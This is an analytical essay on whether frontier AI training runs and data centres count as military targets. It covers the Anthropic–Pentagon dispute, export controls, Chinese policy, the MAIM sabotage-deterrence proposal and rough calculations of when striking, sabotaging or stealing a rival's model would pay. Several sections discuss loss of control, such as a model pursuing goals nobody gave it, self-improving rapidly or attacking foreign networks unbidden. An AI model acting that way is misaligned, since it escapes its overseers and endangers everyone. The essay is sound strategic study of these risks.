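The Intercept cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up air strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. It says Anthropic built Claude partly on 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. This is the New Carlisle site, the largest that Epoch AI tracks. The reports link a model trained there to a war but do not show that any military work took place in the building. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept that past training would not decide the site's status, but that current training of the model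 in military use, for example to improve how it classifies objects, could make a difference.

Iran applied a much broader standard. After the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres, Iranian state television justified them by saying the centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The semi-official Tasnim news agency then listed dozens of facilities in the region, including some of Microsoft's and Google's, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The list appears to be based on the companies' ties to the US government rather than on the work done at each facility.

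### Compulsion and the Anthropic dispute

A government can also show how it regards a technology by trying to compel its maker. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively excluded it from federal work, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Anthropic went to court, and CEPA described the litigation as ongoing.

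Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said during the dispute that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because officials were treating the company as a danger to national security and its model as essential to it. The president can use the Act's first title to put defence orders ahead of a company's other contracts without declaring an emergency, so CEPA's description of the Act as available only in times of crisis is too narrow.

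The dispute was over the terms for military use of an existing model, so the label did not make Anthropic's training runs military. Under an actor test, the company's refusal supports the view that it acted independently. The threat of compulsion partly supports the opposite view, because a rival could infer that the government regarded the model as a defence resource and might take control of it.

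President Joe Biden had already used the Defense Production Act for training itself. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their plans to train "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could, for instance, help non-experts make biological weapons or enable powerful cyber attacks. Until the government set detailed criteria, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The test was therefore based on a model's potential consequences, with a numerical threshold, and companies had to report while they were still preparing the run. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

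### Land and exports

The US government has also offered private developers land on military bases for data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Defense to identify suitable sites and lease them competitively, and that October the Air Force invited proposals for five bases. If a company rented a site, paid for its own building and trained a model there for civilian customers, the run would still be civilian under the actor and funding tests. But foreign analysts would find that harder to believe, because they would see a very large cluster on an air base.

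Export control officials have come closer to a consequence test. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, on the grounds that they could help modernise its armed forces. The restrictions cover commercial as well as military buyers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

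At the same time, the Commerce Department issued guidance on using chips for training. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that a customer will use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The guidance classifies training by expected use, whereas the abandoned rule classified it by size. In January 2026 the department also loosened controls on some chips by considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar products case by case instead of presuming refusal.

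### Proposals for a government project

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to use federal scientific data to train AI models for research. His order compared the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission covers scientific discovery in general, and companies remain free to train their own models.

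*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which a Republican congressman offered in June for the annual defence bill, went further. It would have the Department of Defense assess the value of a centralised and highly secure AGI project led by the department. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, location, staff and defences against Chinese espionage. The department would also prepare strategies to protect model weights and consider borrowing from the rules that protect secret information about nuclear weapons.

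If Congress set up the project that Harrigan wanted the department to assess, the project's training runs would be military under the actor and funding tests, and probably under the activity test. Harrigan's amendment calls only for a study, and an amendment offered to the House Rules Committee has no effect unless it passes several further votes. It is evidence that one legislator thought the idea worth examining, but it is a much weaker sign of national policy than a president's order or an appropriation.

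### China's policy and description of its own effort

Chinese policy deliberately blurs the boundary between civilian and military work. Military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, aims to share technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan applied the strategy to AI, calling for civilian advances to support military command, simulation and equipment. Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in recent years. At the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi spoke instead of integrating national strategies and strategic capabilities, which is a similar aim.

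China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires companies, like other organisations and citizens, to support state intelligence work. According to CEPA, US companies may refuse defence work or set conditions on it, while Chinese firms legally cannot. The Anthropic dispute supports the claim about US companies, though it also shows that refusing can harm a company. The legal duty does not show how often Chinese officials invoke it or whether they have directed a particular training run.

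Reported military use provides more specific evidence. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen procurement notices from People's Liberation Army units that year referred to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model. However, DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army unit or arms maker can use them without a contract or the company's help. Military use therefore shows that a model is useful to armed forces, but it is weak evidence of who directed or paid for its training.

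In diplomacy, Beijing describes its AI effort in largely civilian terms. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative presents AI as a technology for common development and calls on major powers to be prudent about military uses. A 2021 Chinese position paper urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. At home, Xi told the Party's leadership in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and called for a "whole-nation" system to advance it, meaning one that concentrates state, industrial and research resources on a single goal. A foreign analyst could quote the diplomatic texts to argue that Chinese training is civilian, or the domestic ones to argue that it is a state project.

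The United States also classifies Chinese firms by their ties to China's military or defence industry. Under a law that took effect in January 2021, the Department of Defense publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", which can include firms that contribute to the Chinese defence industry through military-civil fusion. In January 2025 it added Tencent, which makes games and messaging software and trains AI models. Tencent called the listing a mistake. American officials would have reason to object if China applied the same standard to Google or OpenAI, which both have defence contracts.

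### Why a state's own words count

Outsiders can rarely observe the purpose of a training run, so they infer it from contracts, orders and public statements. The naval cases show how judges handle such evidence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal noted that, the day after the seizure, Ukraine had described it to the UN Security Council as an act of aggression. Ukraine had also asked Russia to treat the sailors as prisoners of war. Russia wanted the tribunal to treat these statements as admissions against Ukraine's interest, but the tribunal used them only as indications of how Ukraine had understood the events at the time.

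A state's consistent denial that an activity is military can also count. In the earlier South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China, the tribunal held that it should not classify China's construction of artificial islands as military when China had consistently and officially denied this at the highest levels. A state that wants outsiders to regard its companies' training as civilian therefore benefits from saying so consistently, and loses some of that benefit when its leaders say the opposite. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A rival's lawyers could quote that phrase against any later American claim that frontier training is ordinary business.

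Such statements still deserve only limited weight. ITLOS warned that a party's description of an activity may be subjective and differ from its actual conduct. Officials may compare a programme with the Manhattan Project to win money from a legislature or speed up building permits, and governments have an interest in calling their own projects civilian. When calling a run military damages the speaker's legal position, that statement is therefore usually more credible than a statement that the run is civilian.

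A statement is also stronger evidence the more closely it relates to a particular run. A president's remarks about national dominance concern a whole industry and reveal little about one company's next model. A ministry's order to train a named model, with secrecy rules and officers on site, would be much stronger evidence, comparable to the Ukrainian sailing orders the arbitrators relied on.

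## The argument that a leading training run threatens rivals wherever it takes place

A commercial training run can count as civilian under the actor and funding tests and still alarm a foreign government that cares only about what the finished model could do. The writers who take this fear most seriously think a sufficiently capable model would let one state dominate all the others. If they are right, a rival has reason to fear the run wherever it takes place.

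### How a lead in AI might become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it to mean a lead in technology and other resources big enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain such a lead, and thought the answer depended mainly on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rival technology projects are often months or years apart, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States. If the change took days, the leading project would probably complete it before the next one had begun. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would get far ahead.

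Later writers expected AI to advance quickly. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, they argued, progress will no longer depend on the number of skilled people, and each new model will speed up work on the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine.

A short lead might matter much more if AI progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, and some measure of AI ability doubles every d months. The leader's model is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's. A six-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.4 if the doubling time is a year, and 64 if it is one month. There is no agreed unit for "ability", and a rival that stole the leader's methods would shorten the gap. But the calculation helps to explain why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational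 Awareness* (2024) that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid takeoff.

The leader would still have to turn its model into military power. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to help design new weapons of mass destruction, coordinate huge swarms of drones and use cyberattacks to disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Aschenbrenner also imagined robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The leader could use such weapons to disarm its opponents with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes, which would make its position permanent.

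On this view, a rival's best chance to act is before the run ends, because afterwards the owner could use the model to defend itself.

### Where the cluster stands

Aschenbrenner wanted companies to build their largest clusters in the United States or in close democratic allies, and warned against accepting money and cheap power from dictatorships in the Middle East. He argued that a host government might steal the weights or pass them to China, or seize the data centre once the race became tense. The companies were planning these sites as commercial investments, but he already regarded them as strategic because of the models they might one day train.

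His argument qualifies the claim that location makes no difference. Location affects who could end up controlling the model, and a rival's fear depends on who that is. If an American company trains a model in a Gulf state, Chinese officials might worry about the American government, the host government or both. Moving the same run from an American air base to an American business park would do little to reassure them, because the American government could obtain the model in either case.

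### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues turned this fear into a proposal for deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They argue that sabotage is fairly easy and that MAIM therefore already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state that expects sabotage might never make a bid for dominance, in which case its rivals would not have to carry out the threat.

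The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because under MAIM a state threatens to act before the feared weapon exists, rather than to retaliate after an enemy has used it. The state therefore has to decide which of its rival's computing projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this difficulty and urged governments to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. They also recommended building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

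Their proposal therefore targets projects that could lead to dominance, especially those in which AI systems improve their own successors, rather than every large cluster. A company can run such a project on the same chips it uses to answer customers' questions.

### Two reasons for fear

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two dangers from an extremely capable model. A state that controls the model could use it to subdue other states, or the state could lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its own people, because the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it.

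Amadori and colleagues treat these as competing forecasts. People who hold the dominance doctrine assume that the model's operators will be able to control it, while those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect the operators to fail. Both groups expect rapid progress. A foreign government that cannot tell who is right may fear both outcomes, and its expected harm from a run is roughly:

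E = p × [k × D + (1 − k) × C]

Here p is the probability that the run produces a model powerful enough to cause either kind of harm, and k is the probability that the owner keeps control of it. D is the harm to the rival from domination, and C is the harm from loss of control. If the rival thinks the two outcomes equally bad, k drops out and the expected harm is p × D. The rival can then fear the run without settling the technical dispute over whether people could control such a model, which is a considerable strength of the argument for MAIM.

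It also makes reassurance harder. Suppose p is 5% and the rival scores both harms at 100. The expected harm is 5 whether k, the developer's chance of keeping control, is 50% or 90%, so better safety engineering would not reassure this rival. If the leading state could persuade the rival that it would use its power with restraint, D might fall to 40. The expected harm would then be 2.6 if k were 80%.

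Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such promises believable. They find this hardest when the country is certain to gain overwhelming power alone, because a government's current behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act once no one could punish it, and the country's leaders may change. Making the promises believable is easier if the rival doubts that decisive advantages are possible or that the United States would exploit one.

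### Whether a hazardous run is a military one

The danger of losing control of a model is a weak reason for calling its training run military. A chemical plant near a border can kill people in the next country if it explodes, but nobody regards it as a military site for that reason. The owner does not intend the harm and would suffer from it too, so both governments want to prevent it. A threat of domination, by contrast, comes from what a government might choose to do with a working model.

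Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They regard the dangers that a rival might get ahead and that the race might cause a war as familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control as a new kind of danger. They argue that an AI would not need hostile intentions to cause a catastrophe, since it might harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, for example by using resources that people need.

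Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, bases his case for force solely on his belief that a sufficiently capable model would kill everyone, no matter who trained it. In a 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, other states should be willing to destroy the "rogue datacenter" by air strike. He therefore opposed presenting the matter as a conflict between national interests. On his argument, an American run would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

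Yudkowsky's willingness to use bombers does not make the run a military activity. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker, to burn off oil that was polluting the coast. The tanker remained a civilian ship even though the government used military force to deal with the hazard. An uncontrolled training run would be a far greater hazard, but of a comparable kind.

The two fears can reinforce each other, however. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would encourage developers to neglect safety, so a government that starts a crash programme because it fears domination may make loss of control more likely. If a model attacked foreign networks, the victims might also be unable to tell whether its owner had ordered it to. A rival may therefore respond to a hazardous run much as it would to a hostile one, even though the two call for different remedies. Sharing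 safety methods with rivals can reduce the hazard, but it does little to reduce their fear of deliberate domination.

### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

The idea of attacking data centres reached a wider audience in August 2026 through *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He considers what the United States and China might do when both are pursuing it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both have it.

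Press coverage focused on the options he described for the state that has fallen behind. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on sabotaging the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and on the possibility that cyberattacks would not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option, which he called "the most dangerous", was to use missiles and bombs. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also said that conventional munitions can destroy data centres.

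These headlines went further than Stokes's recommendations. The report's summary proposes a scenario exercise in which officials would work out what might lead Washington to act against a Chinese AGI project, and how. Planning for an attack is a serious step, but the summary does not recommend one. It also proposes preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI.

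Stokes also doubts a central part of the dominance argument. He thinks neither state would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI, because it would have to use the technology for valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. His position is consistent, since governments often plan for events they think unlikely. But his doubt means that the best-known recent discussion of bombing data centres offers little support for the claim that the leading cluster will decide the balance of power.

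Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, quickly responded with an editorial that described data centres as civilian infrastructure and called talk of attacking them "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a "strategic threat". It also accused the report of suggesting a "preemptive strike", though an attack on an unfinished model would strictly be preventive.

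The editorial is not a formal statement of Chinese government policy, and it does not discuss whether AGI in Chinese hands would threaten the United States. It concerns what data centres are, while Stokes was asking what a worried government might do. Its description of data centres as civilian also fits awkwardly with Xi Jinping's call for a "whole-nation" effort in AI. But its warning about where such labels would end applies equally to American sites, whoever makes it. The dominance argument gives the state that is behind a reason to fear the leader, so while American companies lead, it gives China more reason to fear American clusters than it gives the United States to fear Chinese ones.

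### Nuclear deterrence

Some critics accept that AI may become extremely capable but deny that this would let one nuclear power dominate another. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Fearon argues that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroyed its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. The opponent could add decoys and move its weapons at random, and no amount of intelligence would let the attacker predict those movements without information it lacks. A cyberattack might disable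 the opponent's command system, but probably not for long.

A missile shield would not settle the matter either, because an opponent could smuggle small bombs into the country or deliver them by sea. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defences is part of the reason.

He uses North Korea to show how little economic size matters against nuclear weapons. Its population is about 2% of China's and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. He concludes that even if AI gave one state an enormous economic lead, that state could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He therefore sees much less reason for extreme measures against another country's AI programme.

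Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had partly anticipated this reply, writing that if people are allowed to assume any capability that the laws of physics permit, no protection is possible and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere. Even racing to build the technology first would make little sense, because no one could trust their own government with such power.

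Fearon's answer is more persuasive on the narrower question of targets. If the prospect of unlimited capability justifies attacking a rival's leading cluster, it also justifies attacking the attacker's own clusters. Rendall and colleagues could accept this, since they want the United States to cooperate on safety and avoid provoking a race. It is a much bigger problem for a strategist who wants to sabotage the rival's project and continue his own.

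Fearon accepts that AI could still create smaller dangers by helping armed forces take or defend territory, especially against opponents without nuclear weapons. A one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military communications could greatly help an attacker for a time, and better targeting might help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. A cluster that produced such abilities would have ordinary military value, like that of a shipyard or an aircraft design office. States without nuclear weapons would have the most reason to fear it, but they are often the least able to attack it.

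Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. In the same collection, the defence analyst Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AI than on what it can do. A rival that wrongly believed a model could deliver dominance could have a reason to attack, but its mistake would not make the run a military asset or give the owner any extra power.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

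A second group of critics doubts that any single model will be decisive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly, but over decades, as organisations learned to work in new ways. Amadori and colleagues group such views under the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state prevail over all others.

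If these critics are right, a country's advantage will depend on how well thousands of firms, offices and military units use AI. Destroying the largest cluster would then be a little like destroying the largest power station in 1920, costly for the owner but unlikely to decide which country became stronger. Fearon makes the related point that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and reorganise the forces that used it.

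The comparison with electricity works better for targeting and logistics than for cyber operations. A finished model solved AISI's hardest simulated network without any new factories, so some military abilities could arrive much faster than a new industry. One company can also keep a model in a file it controls, which is impossible with electricity. But open models have recently followed the best closed ones in cyber skill quickly enough that a lead would erode unless progress suddenly became much faster.

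Chinese policy offers some support for the general-purpose view. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then obtain the results through espionage and apply them better. In that case, sabotaging an American training run could destroy the results they hoped to copy.

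This evidence weakens the American case for fearing Chinese clusters today, but it has less bearing on whether China should fear American ones, since a government can worry about a technology it is not racing to build. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state. This is modest evidence because it comes from military researchers, not the country's leaders, but it shows that private ownership does not necessarily reassure a rival.

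### From "may produce" to "is now"

A training run with a real chance of leading to a decisive advantage is not necessarily a military asset today. It leads to that advantage only if the run succeeds, the model is good enough, its owner turns it into military power, and opponents fail to find an answer. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. Supporters of the dominance doctrine could reasonably reply that a 6% chance of permanent subjugation is intolerable. That risk gives a rival reason to be afraid, but it does not change what the cluster is doing now.

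A future danger matters more now if there will be no later chance to respond to it. Inspectors watch uranium enrichment closely because a state with enough highly enriched uranium can build a weapon in small workshops that are hard to find. A training run is similar because its owner can quickly copy and hide the finished weights. But for weapons that need factories, test ranges and trained crews, a rival would have more chances to notice and respond after the run ended.

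Cyber operations need little besides the model, so they provide the strongest case for treating the training run as the critical moment. But they seem unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence on their own. The weapons that might, such as an enormous missile shield, would take the longest to build.

Rapid self-improvement is the main idea that could close this gap. If a finished model could improve its successors within weeks and then speed up the design and manufacture of weapons, rivals might have too little time to react after the run. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AIs were evidently going through this process. They see early signs of it in the large role AI coding agents already play in AI engineering, but acknowledge serious arguments that it will not happen. The claim about the leading cluster depends far more on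 this disputed forecast than on anything specific to armed forces.

Whether a training run is already a military asset also depends on how far it has progressed. The model's weights are almost random on the first day, but a late checkpoint may already be a capable cyber tool, and a government that took it over would have a military asset at once. For most of a long commercial run, it is more accurate to call the run a possible source of a future military asset.

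### What else the argument would cover

If a site becomes a military asset because a decisive AI might depend on it, the same reasoning applies to much more than clusters. The American defence analyst Mueller lists possible targets in a preventive attack on AI, including laboratories, chip plants, power generation and transmission, factories that make products containing AI, and people from researchers to investors. He was describing what an attacker might choose, without endorsing any of it. The editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese party newspaper, also warned that the reasoning could extend to several of these targets.

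An attacker might limit its targets by concentrating on whatever is hardest to replace, whatever serves the feared project and little else, or whatever is closest to the feared use. These three principles would lead to different targets, as this rough comparison shows.

| Object | Hard to replace? | Serves mainly the feared project? | Close to the feared use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training cluster | Depends on the developer's other sites | Perhaps, while the run lasts | Fairly close |
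| Advanced chip plant | Yes, it takes years | No | No |
| Power station | Somewhat | Only if it supplies the cluster alone | No |
| University department | Yes, if its staff are lost | No | No |
| Copies of the finished weights | No | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of the claim usually rely on the bottleneck principle, but it applies better to chip plants than to the training cluster. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and new plants take years to build. An attack on the plants there would slow nearly every developer, including the attacker's own. By contrast, a developer with a second cluster and an off-site checkpoint could recover within months of losing a training site.

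The other two principles come closer to distinguishing a cluster from a university or a power station. A university trains doctors and civil engineers as well as AI researchers, and many human decisions lie between its lectures and a weapon. A cluster used for a run aimed at rapid self-improvement serves the feared project directly, and comparatively few steps separate it from a weapon. That is a principled reason to treat such a run differently from the rest of the economy.

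This argument depends on what the chips are doing, however, so it stops applying to the cluster when the run ends and the machines go back to answering customers' questions, unless the owner uses them to run the dangerous model itself. The distinction Hendrycks and colleagues draw between destabilising projects and acceptable uses has the same consequence.

Outsiders would find it very hard to tell a training run aimed at self-improvement from an ordinary one, since both can use the same chips, power and cooling. This would be at least as hard as telling military computing from civilian, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, doubts that signals visible from outside a data centre could show that difference on their own.

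## Whether a rival would attack to stop a training run

A government that fears a rival's training run still has to decide whether an attack would help. Bombing the data centre might not stop the model from being built, and it might start a war with a nuclear-armed country. A cluster is a strategic target only for a government that expects to gain more than it loses by attacking it, and two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same cluster.

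### RAND's study of preventive attack

In a paper for RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government, Burdette and Demelash asked whether the race for AGI could lead states to go to war. A state might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. They left technical forecasts aside and asked what would follow politically if rapid progress continued.

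Their framework has four variables, according to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, whether that means war or extreme demands once the rival is stronger

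Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and is under less pressure to attack.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same finding for preventive attacks in general.

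This finding counts against the claim about the leading cluster, which assumes that a trailing state attacks the leader. In the case RAND considers more likely, the leader already has AGI and attacks whoever is catching up. This is plausible because a state with AGI has seen what the technology can do, so it has less need to guess, and it may be better able to limit retaliation. The site most at risk might then be the world's second-best cluster.

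### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. An attack pays if:

p × q × L + B > C

p is the chance, as the rival sees it, that the run will bring its owner a decisive advantage. q is the chance that the attack prevents this, and L is the loss the rival would otherwise suffer. B is any side gain from destroying military workloads on the same site. C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation (in the earlier formula for expected harm, C stood for something else).

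The formula is only illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities, and the numbers below are invented. RAND's variables fit it fairly well. The expected shift in power determines p and L, q is an attack's effectiveness, and C is its cost. A belief that conflict is inevitable lowers C, because a government that expects to fight anyway loses less by starting early.

Suppose L is 100. An open missile strike with a 30% chance of working, a side gain of 5 and a cost of 20 is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.5. Covert sabotage with a 10% chance of working, no side gain and a cost of 2 is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.2. The table shows some variations.

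| Option | q | B | C | Pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Theft of the weights | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Open strike at twice the cost | 0.3 | 5 | 40 | Never pays |
| Open strike on a well-protected programme | 0.15 | 5 | 20 | Never pays, even if p is 1 |
| Covert sabotage of a well-protected programme | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

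Defence jobs running beside a training run make little difference to whether a rival government attacks unless it is already close to doing so, because a rival that fears domination cares far more about the model than about those jobs.

Theft belongs in the table because a rival that copies the weights also loses less. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, called theft arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Wildeford and Delaney themselves judge that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

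The formula compares an attack only with doing nothing, but a government would also compare it with its other options. At p = 0.6, an open strike has a net gain of 3, covert sabotage 4 and theft 11. With these numbers, a strike is better than sabotage only when p exceeds 0.65, and it is never better than theft. A government might still prefer a strike if it feared nobody could control the model, since stealing a dangerous model does not make it safer.

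### What an attack could stop

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage was credible. Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

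The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay took the opposite view, arguing that states can watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing.

The disagreement is partly about what the attacker has to hit. A few missiles could wreck the cluster running the feared project. But a developer with an off-site checkpoint and a spare cluster at half the speed could finish the 90-day run described earlier only 30 days late. To prevent the model from being trained at all, the attacker would have to deny the developer every suitable site, which brings the number of targets closer to Mazarr's hundreds. It is therefore difficult for an attack on a well-prepared developer to be both limited and likely to succeed.

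A delay can still be worth having if progress is fast. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, the leader's model is 64 times as capable as its rival's if AI ability doubles every month. Delaying the leader by 30 days while the rival keeps working cuts the ratio to 32. If ability doubles once a year, the same delay reduces the ratio only from about 1.4 to about 1.3. The case for sabotage therefore depends on the same forecast of rapid self-improvement that makes a rival fear the run.

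Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could put data centres underground or spread a training run over many sites, so that no single facility is worth hitting. Separate sites exchange results more slowly than chips in one building, so a distributed run would be slower or less efficient. A government that seriously feared an attack might accept that.

Covert sabotage is cheaper than an open attack, but its effects are harder to predict. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching uranium. A training run might be easier to disrupt because its chips have to work together continuously, but engineers already save checkpoints so they can recover from hardware failures.

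An attacker could also repeat the sabotage. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. If the attacker carries out all ten because it cannot tell whether an attempt has worked, the total cost is 20 and the campaign is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 0.31. This threshold is higher than for a single attempt because the cost grows faster than the chance of success. Each attempt also gives the developer another chance to discover who is responsible.

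Secrecy also makes MAIM less effective as a deterrent. If sabotage looks like a faulty cooling system, it may delay the run without the developer's government learning that a rival interfered. To deter that government, the attacker has to show that it can and will interfere, which makes retaliation more likely.

### Recognising the dangerous run

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, beginning with an unmistakable red line and good visibility. A government can see missiles coming and knows what they mean. Wildeford and Delaney think AI development lacks both features. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, each much like the last, China has no obvious point at which to act.

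Mazarr goes further and doubts that there will be a single decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Even brilliant results in biology or manufacturing would need years of testing and production before they changed the balance of power. If he is right, p is low for any particular run, and a government that destroyed one would remove only a small part of its rival's progress.

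In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a co-author of the MAIM paper described the intended red line as a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Such a project would probably take months, the commenter wrote, and foreign states could detect and disrupt it. Governments could also use official and unofficial talks to tell one another which projects worried them most.

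This answers the objection that no threshold exists, but the project would still look from outside like ordinary training. A rival would need sources inside the company or access to its systems to tell the difference.

China may well have such access. Delaney reviews the debate over MAIM in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. He argues that China will follow American AI development closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent this. However, access to a laboratory's messages and code would show what its researchers were doing more readily than what the next model could do.

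Good but imperfect intelligence can still leave p quite low. Suppose one large training run in 20 would produce a decisive advantage. An intelligence service raises the alarm for 80% of these dangerous runs, but also for 20% of the ordinary ones. The chance that a run is dangerous, given an alarm, is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

This chance is too low to justify even covert sabotage, given the numbers above. If the service cut its false alarms to 5% of ordinary runs, the chance would rise to about 0.46, which would justify sabotage but not an open strike. Better intelligence can therefore prevent attacks on harmless runs while making attacks on dangerous ones more attractive.

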